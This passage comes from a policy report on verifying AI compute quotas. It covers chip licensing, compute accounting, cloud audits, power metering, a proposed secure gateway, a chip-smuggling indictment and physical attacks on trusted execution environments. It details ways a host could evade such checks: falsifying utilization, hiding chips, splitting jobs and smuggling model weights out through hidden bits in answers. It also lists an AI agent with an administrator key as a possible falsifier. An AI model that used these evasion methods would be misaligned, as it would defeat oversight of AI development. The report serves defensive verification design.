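O'Gara and colleagues expect splitting a job across locations to weaken licenses less than it weakens limits on cluster size. Chips use up their allowances at the same rate whether they work together or separately, so if the provider issues all the licenses jointly, splitting the job doesn't increase the total computation allowed. If the developer uses chips licensed by different providers, or has a large stock of older, unmetered chips, nobody knows the total computation used.

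Even with accurate counting, a developer can make a more capable model without exceeding a limit on its training. Ansari summarizes four methods that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its first training run, and letting the finished model compute for longer before answering. Records that include the earlier models from which a model was developed could cover some of these methods. Longer computation by the finished model would count toward an organization's quota, but not toward a limit on training.

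### The Chip Security Act

The United States has no law that requires chips to enforce compute quotas. The closest proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, is about smuggling. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and a committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill by November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* later reported that the last key lawmaker had agreed to include it in the final package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed that package in December 2026.

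*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to help verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. It could consist of inspections, statements by a trusted company that all chips are accounted for, or signals that confirm a chip's location.

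Three clauses make Huizenga's text very different from a compute quota. The text does not direct the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, but a license scheme needs a throttle. It also does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks, while a license scheme in its stronger forms needs new hardware. Finally, it does not apply to chips inside the United States, and a domestic quota would have to cover American data centers.

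Even the location checks could be weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips back in time for a visit. Rehman says she has no legal training, but the wording supports her point. She also found that the deadline for the first mechanisms had grown from 180 days in the original bill to a year.

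The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 its American trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company's later actions are better evidence. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for US government audits. This suggests that tracking works with cooperative customers, but it is little evidence that tracking would work with customers who try to deceive it.

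### Why a location check is not a quota

A typical location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. The server sends a nonce and the chip signs it, as in remote attestation. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, even at the speed of light, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Real connections are slower and less direct. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the location.

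The answer would be the same whether the chip had been idle all month or had done 10²¹ FLOP. It also doesn't show who used the chip, since a customer in another country can rent it over the internet. The AI Overwatch Act, a separate measure in the defense package, has provisions restricting such remote access by Chinese AI companies, but they don't set a compute quota either.

A future license scheme could still reuse parts of a location system. Both need a secret key in each chip and a way to check the chip's signature. A provider that issues licenses jointly also needs to know who has which chips. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the law covers. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty, but the June version leaves the decision to the department.

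## Accounting for all the computing in a data center

A regulator that knows how many chips a data center has can check a compute quota without a meter in each chip. The method, compute accounting, works like a balance sheet. Each chip provides 720 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the operator has to say where those hours went:

known chips × available time = declared workloads + idle time.

If someone runs an undeclared job, the right-hand side will be smaller than the left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Some gap is therefore acceptable, as long as it is too small for the forbidden job.

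Here is one month for a data center with 10,000 chips:

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Declared workloads | 6,100,000 |
| Idle time and repairs | 600,000 |
| Unexplained | 500,000 |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilization, the unexplained hours could hold

500,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is about 7% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a verifier could rule out a secret training run of that size in that month. But the same gap over 14 months would be enough for one, so the verifier also has to add up the gaps over time. A small percentage gap is less reassuring in a larger facility, because with a million chips, 2% could amount to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP every month.

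Declared work and idle time both need evidence. An operator could report a secret job as idle time or claim that it was a weather simulation. A verifier can re-run samples of declared AI work, but other kinds of work need different tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that operators could move this other work to ordinary processors, or let the verifier inspect it openly if it isn't sensitive.

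### Auditing what a cloud provider supplies

Cloud companies divide their chips among many customers, so checking a quota on one customer requires a separate total of the computing each customer uses. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose "compute provisioning audits" for this. The audits are meant for a possible future rule that would let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it supplied no more than a certain amount of computing to non-US customers. US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026.

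The audit has four steps:

1. The provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, along with any measurements of utilization or power.
2. It calculates each customer's computation as peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed.
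4. Twice a year, it reports the totals and supporting records to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or to an accredited auditor.

A customer that uses 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% utilization, would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the provider cannot measure utilization, it may use a default value or estimate the computation from power consumption.

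The provider carries out all four steps itself and supplies nearly every input:

| Input | Source in the audit | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per second | The chip's specification | Testing a sample of the chips |
| Utilization | The provider's measurements or a default value | Re-running part of the job |
| Active seconds | The provider's logs | Power meters |
| Number of accelerators | The provider's allocation records | Inspection of the machines |

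The comparison in step 3 can catch a job that the provider forgot to include in one set of records, but not one that it deliberately left out of both. An auditor might have more success looking for payments, since a provider that secretly supplies 1,000 accelerators normally wants to be paid for them. Baker and colleagues list financial audits as a supplementary check, though companies can forge financial documents too.

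Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, meaning a sophisticated actor could evade them. This rating is their judgment rather than a test result. Ansari rates monitoring through billing records as deployable today because providers already collect the data. The two ratings are compatible because records that are easy to collect can still be false.

### How understated utilization hides work

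Utilization is probably the easiest of the four inputs to falsify, because it varies so much for legitimate reasons. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming.

A data center can underreport its computing without hiding any chips. Suppose the data center with 10,000 chips runs at 50% utilization all month but reports 40%. It has done 1.30 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reports 1.04 × 10²⁵. The missing 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is more than three times what could have been done during the unexplained hours in the first example.

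The same false utilization figure can also hide computing in a balance of chip-hours. A declared training run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 5 million chip-hours at 40% utilization but only 4 million at 50%. If the operator claims 40% and achieves 50%, the declared run appears to use a million chip-hours that were actually free for other work, enough for another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 50% utilization.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier ignore the claimed utilization and assume that the operator ran the job about as efficiently as anyone could. In this example, the declared run would account for only 4 million hours. This is unfair to an honest developer that achieved only 40%, because it would be left with a million hours it could not account for. The verifier could help such a developer speed up its programs, perhaps for a fee, since the developer would save on electricity.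 The verifier could also estimate the best achievable utilization from similar jobs, since training runs commonly reach about 50%. An operator that secretly found a faster method could still use the hours it saved without declaring them.

### Measuring power

A power meter produces a figure that the operator's software cannot change, provided the meter itself is secure. To turn energy into computation, the verifier multiplies power by the number of operations the chip performs per joule and adds up the result over time:

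operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) × *E*(*t*) d*t*,

where *P* is power in watts and *E* is operations per joule. If 10,000 chips draw 700 watts each for 30 days, they use 5,040 megawatt-hours. At 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, this comes to about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

The total energy is easy to measure, but *E* is not, because it depends on the precision of the arithmetic, how much data the chip moves, and the chip's clock speed and temperature. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

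The same power reading can also fit different jobs. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while those from another fit either 200 units of A or 100 of B. An operator could run 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. The readings would fit the false declaration as well as the true one. Baker and colleagues would require operators to declare an approximately efficient combination, which would rule out the false declaration because it puts each job on the server less suited to it.

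Even an exact count of operations wouldn't show how many were useful. Training programs often repeat calculations because this is faster than fetching stored results. An operator could claim to repeat more calculations than it does and use the unaccounted computing for secret work. A verifier could limit how many repeated operations it accepts, but banning them would make honest training considerably less efficient.

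The verifier could instead compare power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their workloads. Nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power alone, either.

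Small jobs are especially hard to find in a building's total power use. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. In a 10-megawatt data center, that is 1.5% of the load, about as large as the daily variation in speed that Meta saw.

Power meters on individual chips would show much more clearly how much power goes to computing, but they might require changes to the design of every server. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, though the verifier then has to subtract the power used for cooling and other equipment. Meters on each server or rack are a compromise. With any of these meters, inspectors also need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

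### Network taps and the secure gateway

Network taps copy some of the data that chips and servers exchange, so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Capturing all of the data would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects AI chips, some of which is built into the same package as the chip. Taps placed farther from the chips capture less. The verifier can learn little from encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the keys.

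In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed tapping only the connections between a data center and the outside world. Their secure gateway would hash everything that enters or leaves.

The operator fears that the verifier will use the gateway to steal a model, and the verifier fears that the operator will make it produce false hashes. A processor that both sides trust would solve this, but it is difficult to prove that a chip has no hidden circuits. The gateway instead relies on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber so that each side gets a copy of what the other side's equipment sends.

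An outgoing packet of data would go through the gateway like this:

1. Before the packet arrives, the operator and the verifier each commit to a random number, reveal it, and combine the two. Neither can choose the result alone.
2. The gateway uses these shared random numbers to overwrite parts of the packet's header, such as port numbers, where the operator could otherwise hide a message.
3. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot send a message through the gaps between them.
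4. It hashes the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The operator receives a copy and can confirm that nothing else went out.
5. Later, the verifier selects hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the computation.

If the operator misreports 0.1% of its records, checking a random sample of 3,200 hashes has a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting. The verifier could guess short messages from their hashes, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or covering many packets with each hash.

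Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, and stock exchanges already use fast network taps, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Someone still needs to build a working prototype of the complete design, and security specialists need to try to break it.

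The operator would also have to store the original data. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. This estimate covers only the drives, but it is deliberately high, and compressing the tokens or packaging them more efficiently could greatly reduce it.

The gateway does not directly detect secret work inside the data center. It is meant to stop the results from leaving, and some could still get out:

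- **Hidden data in answers.** Re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its exact words, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. With 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the operator controls every answer. Exactly reproducible AI services would close most of this channel.
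- **Faked breakdowns.** The operator can send about 1,000 bits a day by choosing when an answer breaks off. That is far too little for a model, but it is enough to report which of several secret experiments worked.
- **Other routes.** Radio signals, power lines and even heat can carry information past the gateway, so the building needs physical monitoring too.

For a compute quota, the gateway would therefore work best with the chip-hour balance. If re-running shows that the declared answers are genuine, the chips must have spent time producing them. The time left for other work still depends on the number of chips and their utilization.

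### Six layers with different weaknesses

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. The layers differ in how much access an operator must give and how much they risk exposing its secrets.

| Layer | Access needed | Cost to secrecy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chip designs and system software | Records of code and data need confidential analysis | Flawed chips may need replacing |
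| Network taps | Data links, and keys if the traffic is encrypted | A tap could contain a hidden spying function | The best versions need new hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors | Servers, plus code and data for re-running | Sensors could spy too; re-running needs a secure facility | Imprecise estimates |
| Whistleblower programs | Private meetings with staff | Staff could disclose too much | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
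| Interviews | Regular meetings with staff | Questions could stray beyond the agreement | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | No permission from the operator | Spying has no agreed limits | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Extra layers of verification add little if they all miss the same thing. For example, power meters and network taps in one building both miss an undeclared second building. Baker and colleagues therefore combine meters and taps with checks on where chips go after they leave the factory.

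Whistleblowers and interviews are valuable additions to technical measurements because they have very different weaknesses. As with colluding customers, the risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of exposure would be 94% for a project with 287 people but 18% for one with 20. AI systems that take over engineering work could make small teams more common.

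Several precautions would protect the operator's secrets. Both sides could agree on simple, open designs for taps and sensors, and the operator could take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. The devices could stay disconnected from the internet, and inspectors could read them on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The verifier could re-run work on its own computers in a building where the operator controls what information leaves.

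Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and off-chip technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation, so they could start first.

### Customers who split their work

A customer can stay below a compute limit at every cloud provider and still exceed it overall. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a customer buys 3 × 10²³ FLOP from each of five providers. Each provider can truthfully report that the customer used less than a third of the limit, but the customer's total is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

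Avellar and Grunewald think providers would need a platform for sharing information, like those financial companies use to detect fraud. Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. In the example, all five providers would issue a warning if the threshold were 25% of the limit, but none would if it were 50%. Small purchases matter too, because a customer could use 50 providers instead of five.

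A shared total also requires providers to recognize when accounts belong to the same customer. If the five accounts belong to five companies with a common owner, comparing names won't reveal the connection. Providers would have to check who ultimately owns each customer, and a skilled evader can hide behind front companies. Sharing the figures would also tell competitors how much each provider's customers buy. Providers could avoid this by reporting only to the regulator, which would add up the figures.

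Even complete cloud records leave out chips that the customer owns. The regulator would have to add those chips' computation to the cloud total, so it would need to know that the chips exist.

### Chips missing from the inventory

If the data center with 10,000 chips has another 1,000 in an undeclared building, those chips provide 720,000 extra chip-hours a month. The declared site's accounts can still balance, because they omit both the capacity of the undeclared chips and the work done on them.

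Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward rather than searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas an operator can disguise a data center or spread its work over many small sites. Inspectors would first count the existing chips, then use cameras or repeat visits to check that they stay in place. The history of nuclear inspections supports starting with the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program partly because its early inspections focused on individual facilities.

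American export records are a poor substitute for an inventory. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS knows from license applications and export filings how many chips companies have shipped, but generally not how many are at a site today. Only certain approved data centers abroad have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

With a reliable list, an inspector can check a random sample of serial numbers. If 10% of the chips are missing, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one missing chip. But the inspector also has to recognize a fake chip put in place of a missing one.

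### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They were co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. The servers were worth $2.5 billion, according to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026). Super Micro was not a defendant and said it was cooperating with investigators.

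Prosecutors allege that the men ordered the servers through a company in Southeast Asia, then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. To deceive inspectors, they allegedly staged thousands of "dummies," nonworking copies of the servers. The Justice Department said surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to move labels from real servers to dummies (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer*).

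The alleged deception got past two kinds of inspection. The manufacturer's compliance auditor was supposed to examine the servers at a rented warehouse. According to the indictment, he was elsewhere, at entertainment the Southeast Asian company had paid for, and Sun sent him photos and videos. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers that had already gone to China.

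Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. When he did, the charges against the other two were still unproven. Liaw had pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, and Chang was a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

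The alleged quantities would matter for a compute quota. According to Singh and colleagues, the Justice Department claimed that servers worth over half a billion dollars went to China between April and mid-May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, a price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, that sum would buy almost 17,000 chips. Servers contain other expensive parts, so the real number was presumably lower, but it could still have been enough for a cluster of about 10,000 chips.

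Power meters would not have exposed the dummies, because nobody expects servers in storage to draw power. Location checks also work only on chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should verify the identity of the people who receive them, check labels for tampering, and confirm that the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a chip chosen by the inspector and have it sign a fresh nonce with its secret key, which a dummy with a copied label cannot do.

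Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would examine it. Owners could probably manage this, because data centers already replace broken chips. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. A smuggler who had kept only labels and empty cases would have no genuine chip to send. But BIS can only request chips it knows about, so the method needs a central registry, which may be missing chips resold abroad.

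## What a host in control of the machines can still falsify

A check on a usage limit is worth something only if some of its evidence is outside the host's control, so that the host cannot produce it falsely, alter it later or withhold it at will. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a host has secretly raised a quota, and the host then passes an audit that every honest host passes. If a dishonest host can always fake the evidence, it passes too, and the chance stays at 10%. If it can fake the evidence only one time in 20, a pass lowers the chance to

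(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%.

Hoque and colleagues call a related problem the trust paradox. Every audit has to rely on some evidence, and the token audits they tested relied on the evidence that a provider has the strongest reason to manipulate. Legal compute thresholds have the same weakness. In his paper on hardware, Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

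### What cryptography can and cannot replace

Proofs of computation, such as Sable's, cover only the calls that the host submits, just as receipts do. For those calls, the verifier doesn't have to trust the host about which model produced which answer. Even a host that owns every machine can't forge a proof, because the verifier checks it on a separate computer.

The verifier also has to trust the program that checks the proof. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why this is hard in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described an attack on a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into machine instructions:

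1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret way in.
2. The attacker changes it again so that it recognises its own source code and adds both changes to every new copy of itself.
3. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code but keeps the altered compiler in use.

Anyone who reads the source code afterwards will find nothing wrong, and recompiling everything from that clean source will restore the backdoor. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. He added that such alterations become harder to find at lower levels, such as processor microcode.

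Thompson's attack matters because outsiders would use reproducible builds to connect a gate's measurement to its source code. If the host and the inspector use the same altered compiler, they get the same hash, and both copies of the gate contain the same hidden exemption for a favoured account. An inspector can guard against this with diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. The inspector compiles the first compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile that source code again. If the first compiler is honest and its builds are reproducible, the final output should match the first compiler's binary bit for bit. To defeat this method, a host would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

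Nobody can meet Thompson's standard in full, because no regulator builds its own processors, operating system and compilers. Cryptography helps because an outsider then has to trust only a checking program, some keys and the machine that runs the check, and can get each of these from someone other than the host.

Cryptography cannot make a host hand over evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty, and that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. For a compute quota, such a rule would need a deadline and a list of records the host must keep. Otherwise the host could claim that a missing record never existed.

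### Four levels of control

This table arranges hosts by what they control and can therefore falsify. Each row includes the powers in the rows above it.

| What the host controls | Example | Evidence it can falsify | Checks that still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator account | A rogue employee, or an AI agent with an administrator's key | Settings, and any log the account can edit | Logs signed with keys kept elsewhere; a second person's approval; all the checks below |
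| All the software | A provider that rents machines from a cloud company | Its own logs, usage meters and response headers, at the moment it writes them | Other parties' receipts; attested gates; the cloud company's records |
| The hardware | A developer with its own data center | Attestation from current TEEs; counters in existing chips | Proofs and re-runs checked on the verifier's machines; outside power meters; inspections |
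| Chip design or manufacture | A state with its own chip industry | Any key, meter or throttle inside the chip | The same outside checks, if the verifier uses other chips |

Someone with a single administrator account can change a limit but usually cannot stop another system from recording the change, unless the account also controls that system.

A host that controls all the software can make its own logs false or incomplete from the start. A regulator then needs records that other parties create, or an attested gate with a signing key that the host's software should not be able to access.

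A host with physical control can open machines, replace parts and install extra machines that no inspector has seen. Proofs remain valid because forging one is a mathematical problem that physical access doesn't make easier. Re-runs are also still useful because the verifier does them on its own equipment.

A host that designs the chips could build in a second signing key, or a meter that skips certain instructions. This is a practical concern even for companies, since Google designs AI chips that it also uses. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. One of their open research tasks is to scan a finished chip and check its layout against the published design. Until that works at scale, a verifier could re-run samples on another manufacturer's chips, but would have to tolerate larger rounding differences.

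### A 20% rise, followed through the checks

Suppose an AI developer with 10,000 chips has promised a regulator that one internal research project will use no more than 1 million chip-hours a month. Someone then raises the limit to 1.2 million in the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, without telling anyone outside the company, and the project uses the full amount. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilization, the extra 200,000 chip-hours amount to 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP a month.

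| Check | Record that would contradict the rise | When that record stops being independent |
|---|---|---|
| Probing until refusal | The point at which the scheduler refuses a regulator's test job | When the host controls all the software and can treat the test job differently |
| Log of rule changes | An entry changing 1 million to 1.2 million | When the host controls all the software and can apply a change without an entry |
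| Receipts | The project's job receipts, which add up to 1.2 million | From the start, because the project and the host belong to the same company |
| Attested gate | A limit of 1 million signed by the regulator, and a report that the approved gate is running | When the host controls the hardware and can forge the report |
| Chip licenses | The regulator's list of the licenses it issued | When the host can defeat the chip's protection, or designed the chip |
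| Proofs and re-runs | None, unless the host submits the extra jobs | Not applicable |
| Chip-hour balance | An inspector's count of the chips, set against the declared work | When the host controls the site and can hide machines |
| Power measurement | The electricity supplier's meter readings | When the site has a power source that the supplier doesn't measure |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | A statement from someone who knew | When everyone who knows is loyal to the host |

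If one employee made the change alone, the log of rule changes would show the old value, the new value and the time. If the whole company is behind it, the remaining independent records are much less precise. The extra 200,000 chip-hours are only 2.8% of the data center's monthly capacity of 7.2 million. The balance worked out earlier for a site of this size left 500,000 chip-hours unexplained, so the whole overrun would fit within that amount.

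The electricity meter has the same problem. At 700 watts a chip, the extra work would use 140 of the site's 5,040 megawatt-hours, or 2.8%, and the meter would show a smaller increase than that because idle chips also draw power. A supplier's meter is hard to falsify, but a change this small could easily come from ordinary variation in the declared work.

These checks would work better for a quota that covers the whole site. If the quota were the 6.1 million chip-hours of declared work in that balance, using a 20% increase would require another 1.22 million. The balance has only 1.1 million chip-hours outside declared work, including idle time and repairs, so the host could not use the whole increase.

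A regulator could get similar precision for a single project by giving it separate machines. A quota of 1 million chip-hours a month equals 1,389 chips running continuously. If the project had only those chips, with their own electricity meter and no connection to the rest of the cluster, it would need 278 more to use the higher limit. An inspector is far more likely to notice 278 extra chips than a 2.8% difference in a site's total.

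### Physical attacks on current TEEs

Attestation is weaker against a host with physical control of the machines than one would expect from its cryptography. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that Schneier (2025) describes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* as defeating the latest TEE protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted (The Hacker News, 2025). They also showed that someone with such keys could run AI workloads without any protection and defeat the purpose of NVIDIA's GPU attestation. There was no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

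The chipmakers mostly answered that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel acknowledges in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, also used physical access to defeat Intel's protection on older processors. Intel called those attacks out of scope too and did not plan to list them in the public vulnerability catalogue, though it recommended an optional memory-protection mode as an additional defense.

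AMD has been willing to fix at least one problem of this kind that it considers outside what the product promises to resist. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates, the first dated 2 December 2025, for a different attack that needs physical access.

Research in 2026 has not restored the guarantee. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May, showed that software alone could extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, so attestation is weaker even against hosts that never open a machine. In September, *TEE Anchor* concluded that properly fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM would require changes to the processor hardware. A host could therefore go on using affected machines for years.

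*TEE Anchor* also points out that these physical attacks require someone to install a device in the machine, so tightly guarded data centers resist them better. This reassures a bank that rents protected machines from a cloud company, because the guards keep strangers out and the cloud company has little reason to attack its own customers. A regulator checking a company's quota can't rely on the guards, because that company employs them. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes TEEs as a way to reduce the trust users place in remote servers they don't control, but current products still require trust in whoever has physical access to the machines.

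In the research project example, a host with a stolen attestation key could run a gate with a limit of 1.2 million and sign a report that the approved gate is running. The report would contain the regulator's fresh nonce, valid certificates and the expected measurement. A ledger that protects the counter against rollback would also fail if all its machines were in the host's building. If the ledger had three machines and required two to agree, the regulator or another independent party would have to keep at least two of them elsewhere.

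A regulator can also limit what a host can do with one stolen key. If it accepts reports only from a list of inspected chips, a key from an unlisted chip bought second-hand is useless. It could also question reports in which one chip seems to do more work than its type can handle. Neither precaution helps if the host takes the key from a listed chip and claims a believable amount of work.

### Enclosures, seals and cameras

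Protection against physical access can either react to tampering or just leave evidence of it. The enclosures proposed for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would react by erasing the signing key or destroying the chip. Since the 2025 attacks used parts of the machine outside the processor, an enclosure meant to stop them would probably have to cover the whole server. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing such tamper-proof enclosures as unfinished research.

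An enclosure that disables its chip in response to tampering leaves the dead chip as evidence. Operators recorded a replacement rate of 0.45% a year for one group of GPUs. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to ordinary faults, and a host that destroyed three while learning how to open the enclosures could report them as ordinary failures too. Inspectors would need to collect every failed chip and find out why it died.

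A seal is a cheaper device that should show if someone has opened a machine, though it can't stop them. It works only if an inspector returns, knows what the original seal looked like and can recognise a repair or a copy. In the 1990s and 2000s, Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested well over a hundred kinds of seal and found that a practised person with simple tools could defeat most of them quickly. They also found cheap countermeasures for many of the seals, often just better training for inspectors.

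Even imperfect seals can expose tampering on many machines. Suppose the 10,000 chips are in 1,250 sealed servers, and the host opens 250 of them to disable their meters. An inspector who checks 30 seals at random and recognises half of the broken ones has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if the host has to open only one server to steal an attestation key, the same inspection has a 1.2% chance of detecting it. Seals are therefore much better evidence that meters are intact than that keys are safe, because a host would have to defeat the meters one by one, while a single stolen key is useful.

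Cameras can show whether anyone has removed machines or opened a rack between visits. The regulator has to store or at least countersign the footage, since the host could alter anything kept on its own server. The camera is also in the host's building, so it needs its own seal, which an inspector has to check in person. Inspectors can be deceived too, as allegedly happened with dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

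Ansari argues in his hardware paper that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance, like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. Scher and Thiergart think that more access for inspectors can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Both positions are sensible, but they depend on the host letting inspectors in often enough to find broken seals promptly. Inspectors who visit once a year could discover tampering 11 months after the extra computation began.

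### Twenty mechanisms against a state-level host

*Beyond Training*, Ansari's taxonomy from September 2026, gives the broadest assessment of what survives a hostile host. It rates each of the twenty mechanisms against adversaries with three levels of capability and four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies the model through further training. The deployer, which runs the model for others, corresponds to the host.

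Each rating is adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. Ansari chose the more pessimistic rating when in doubt, but he also made some generous assumptions. Where providers' versions of a mechanism differed, he generally rated the strongest one, and he rated attested inference as he expected it to work once providers offered it through their APIs.

| Adversary's capability | Adequate against the deployer | Partial against the deployer | Inadequate against the deployer | Adequate against a user |
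|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Medium | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| High (state level) | 0 | 3 | 17 | 3 |

Ansari rated no mechanism adequate against a state-level deployer, mainly because most of them rely on records, filters or quotas on a commercial platform, and a state can run its models elsewhere. Three mechanisms received partial ratings: remote attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's calls to outside tools, and rate limiting. A state could in principle compromise the keys behind the attestation and the signatures. Rate limiting was rated partial because a deployer that wants to operate at commercial scale still has to go through a platform that enforces quotas.

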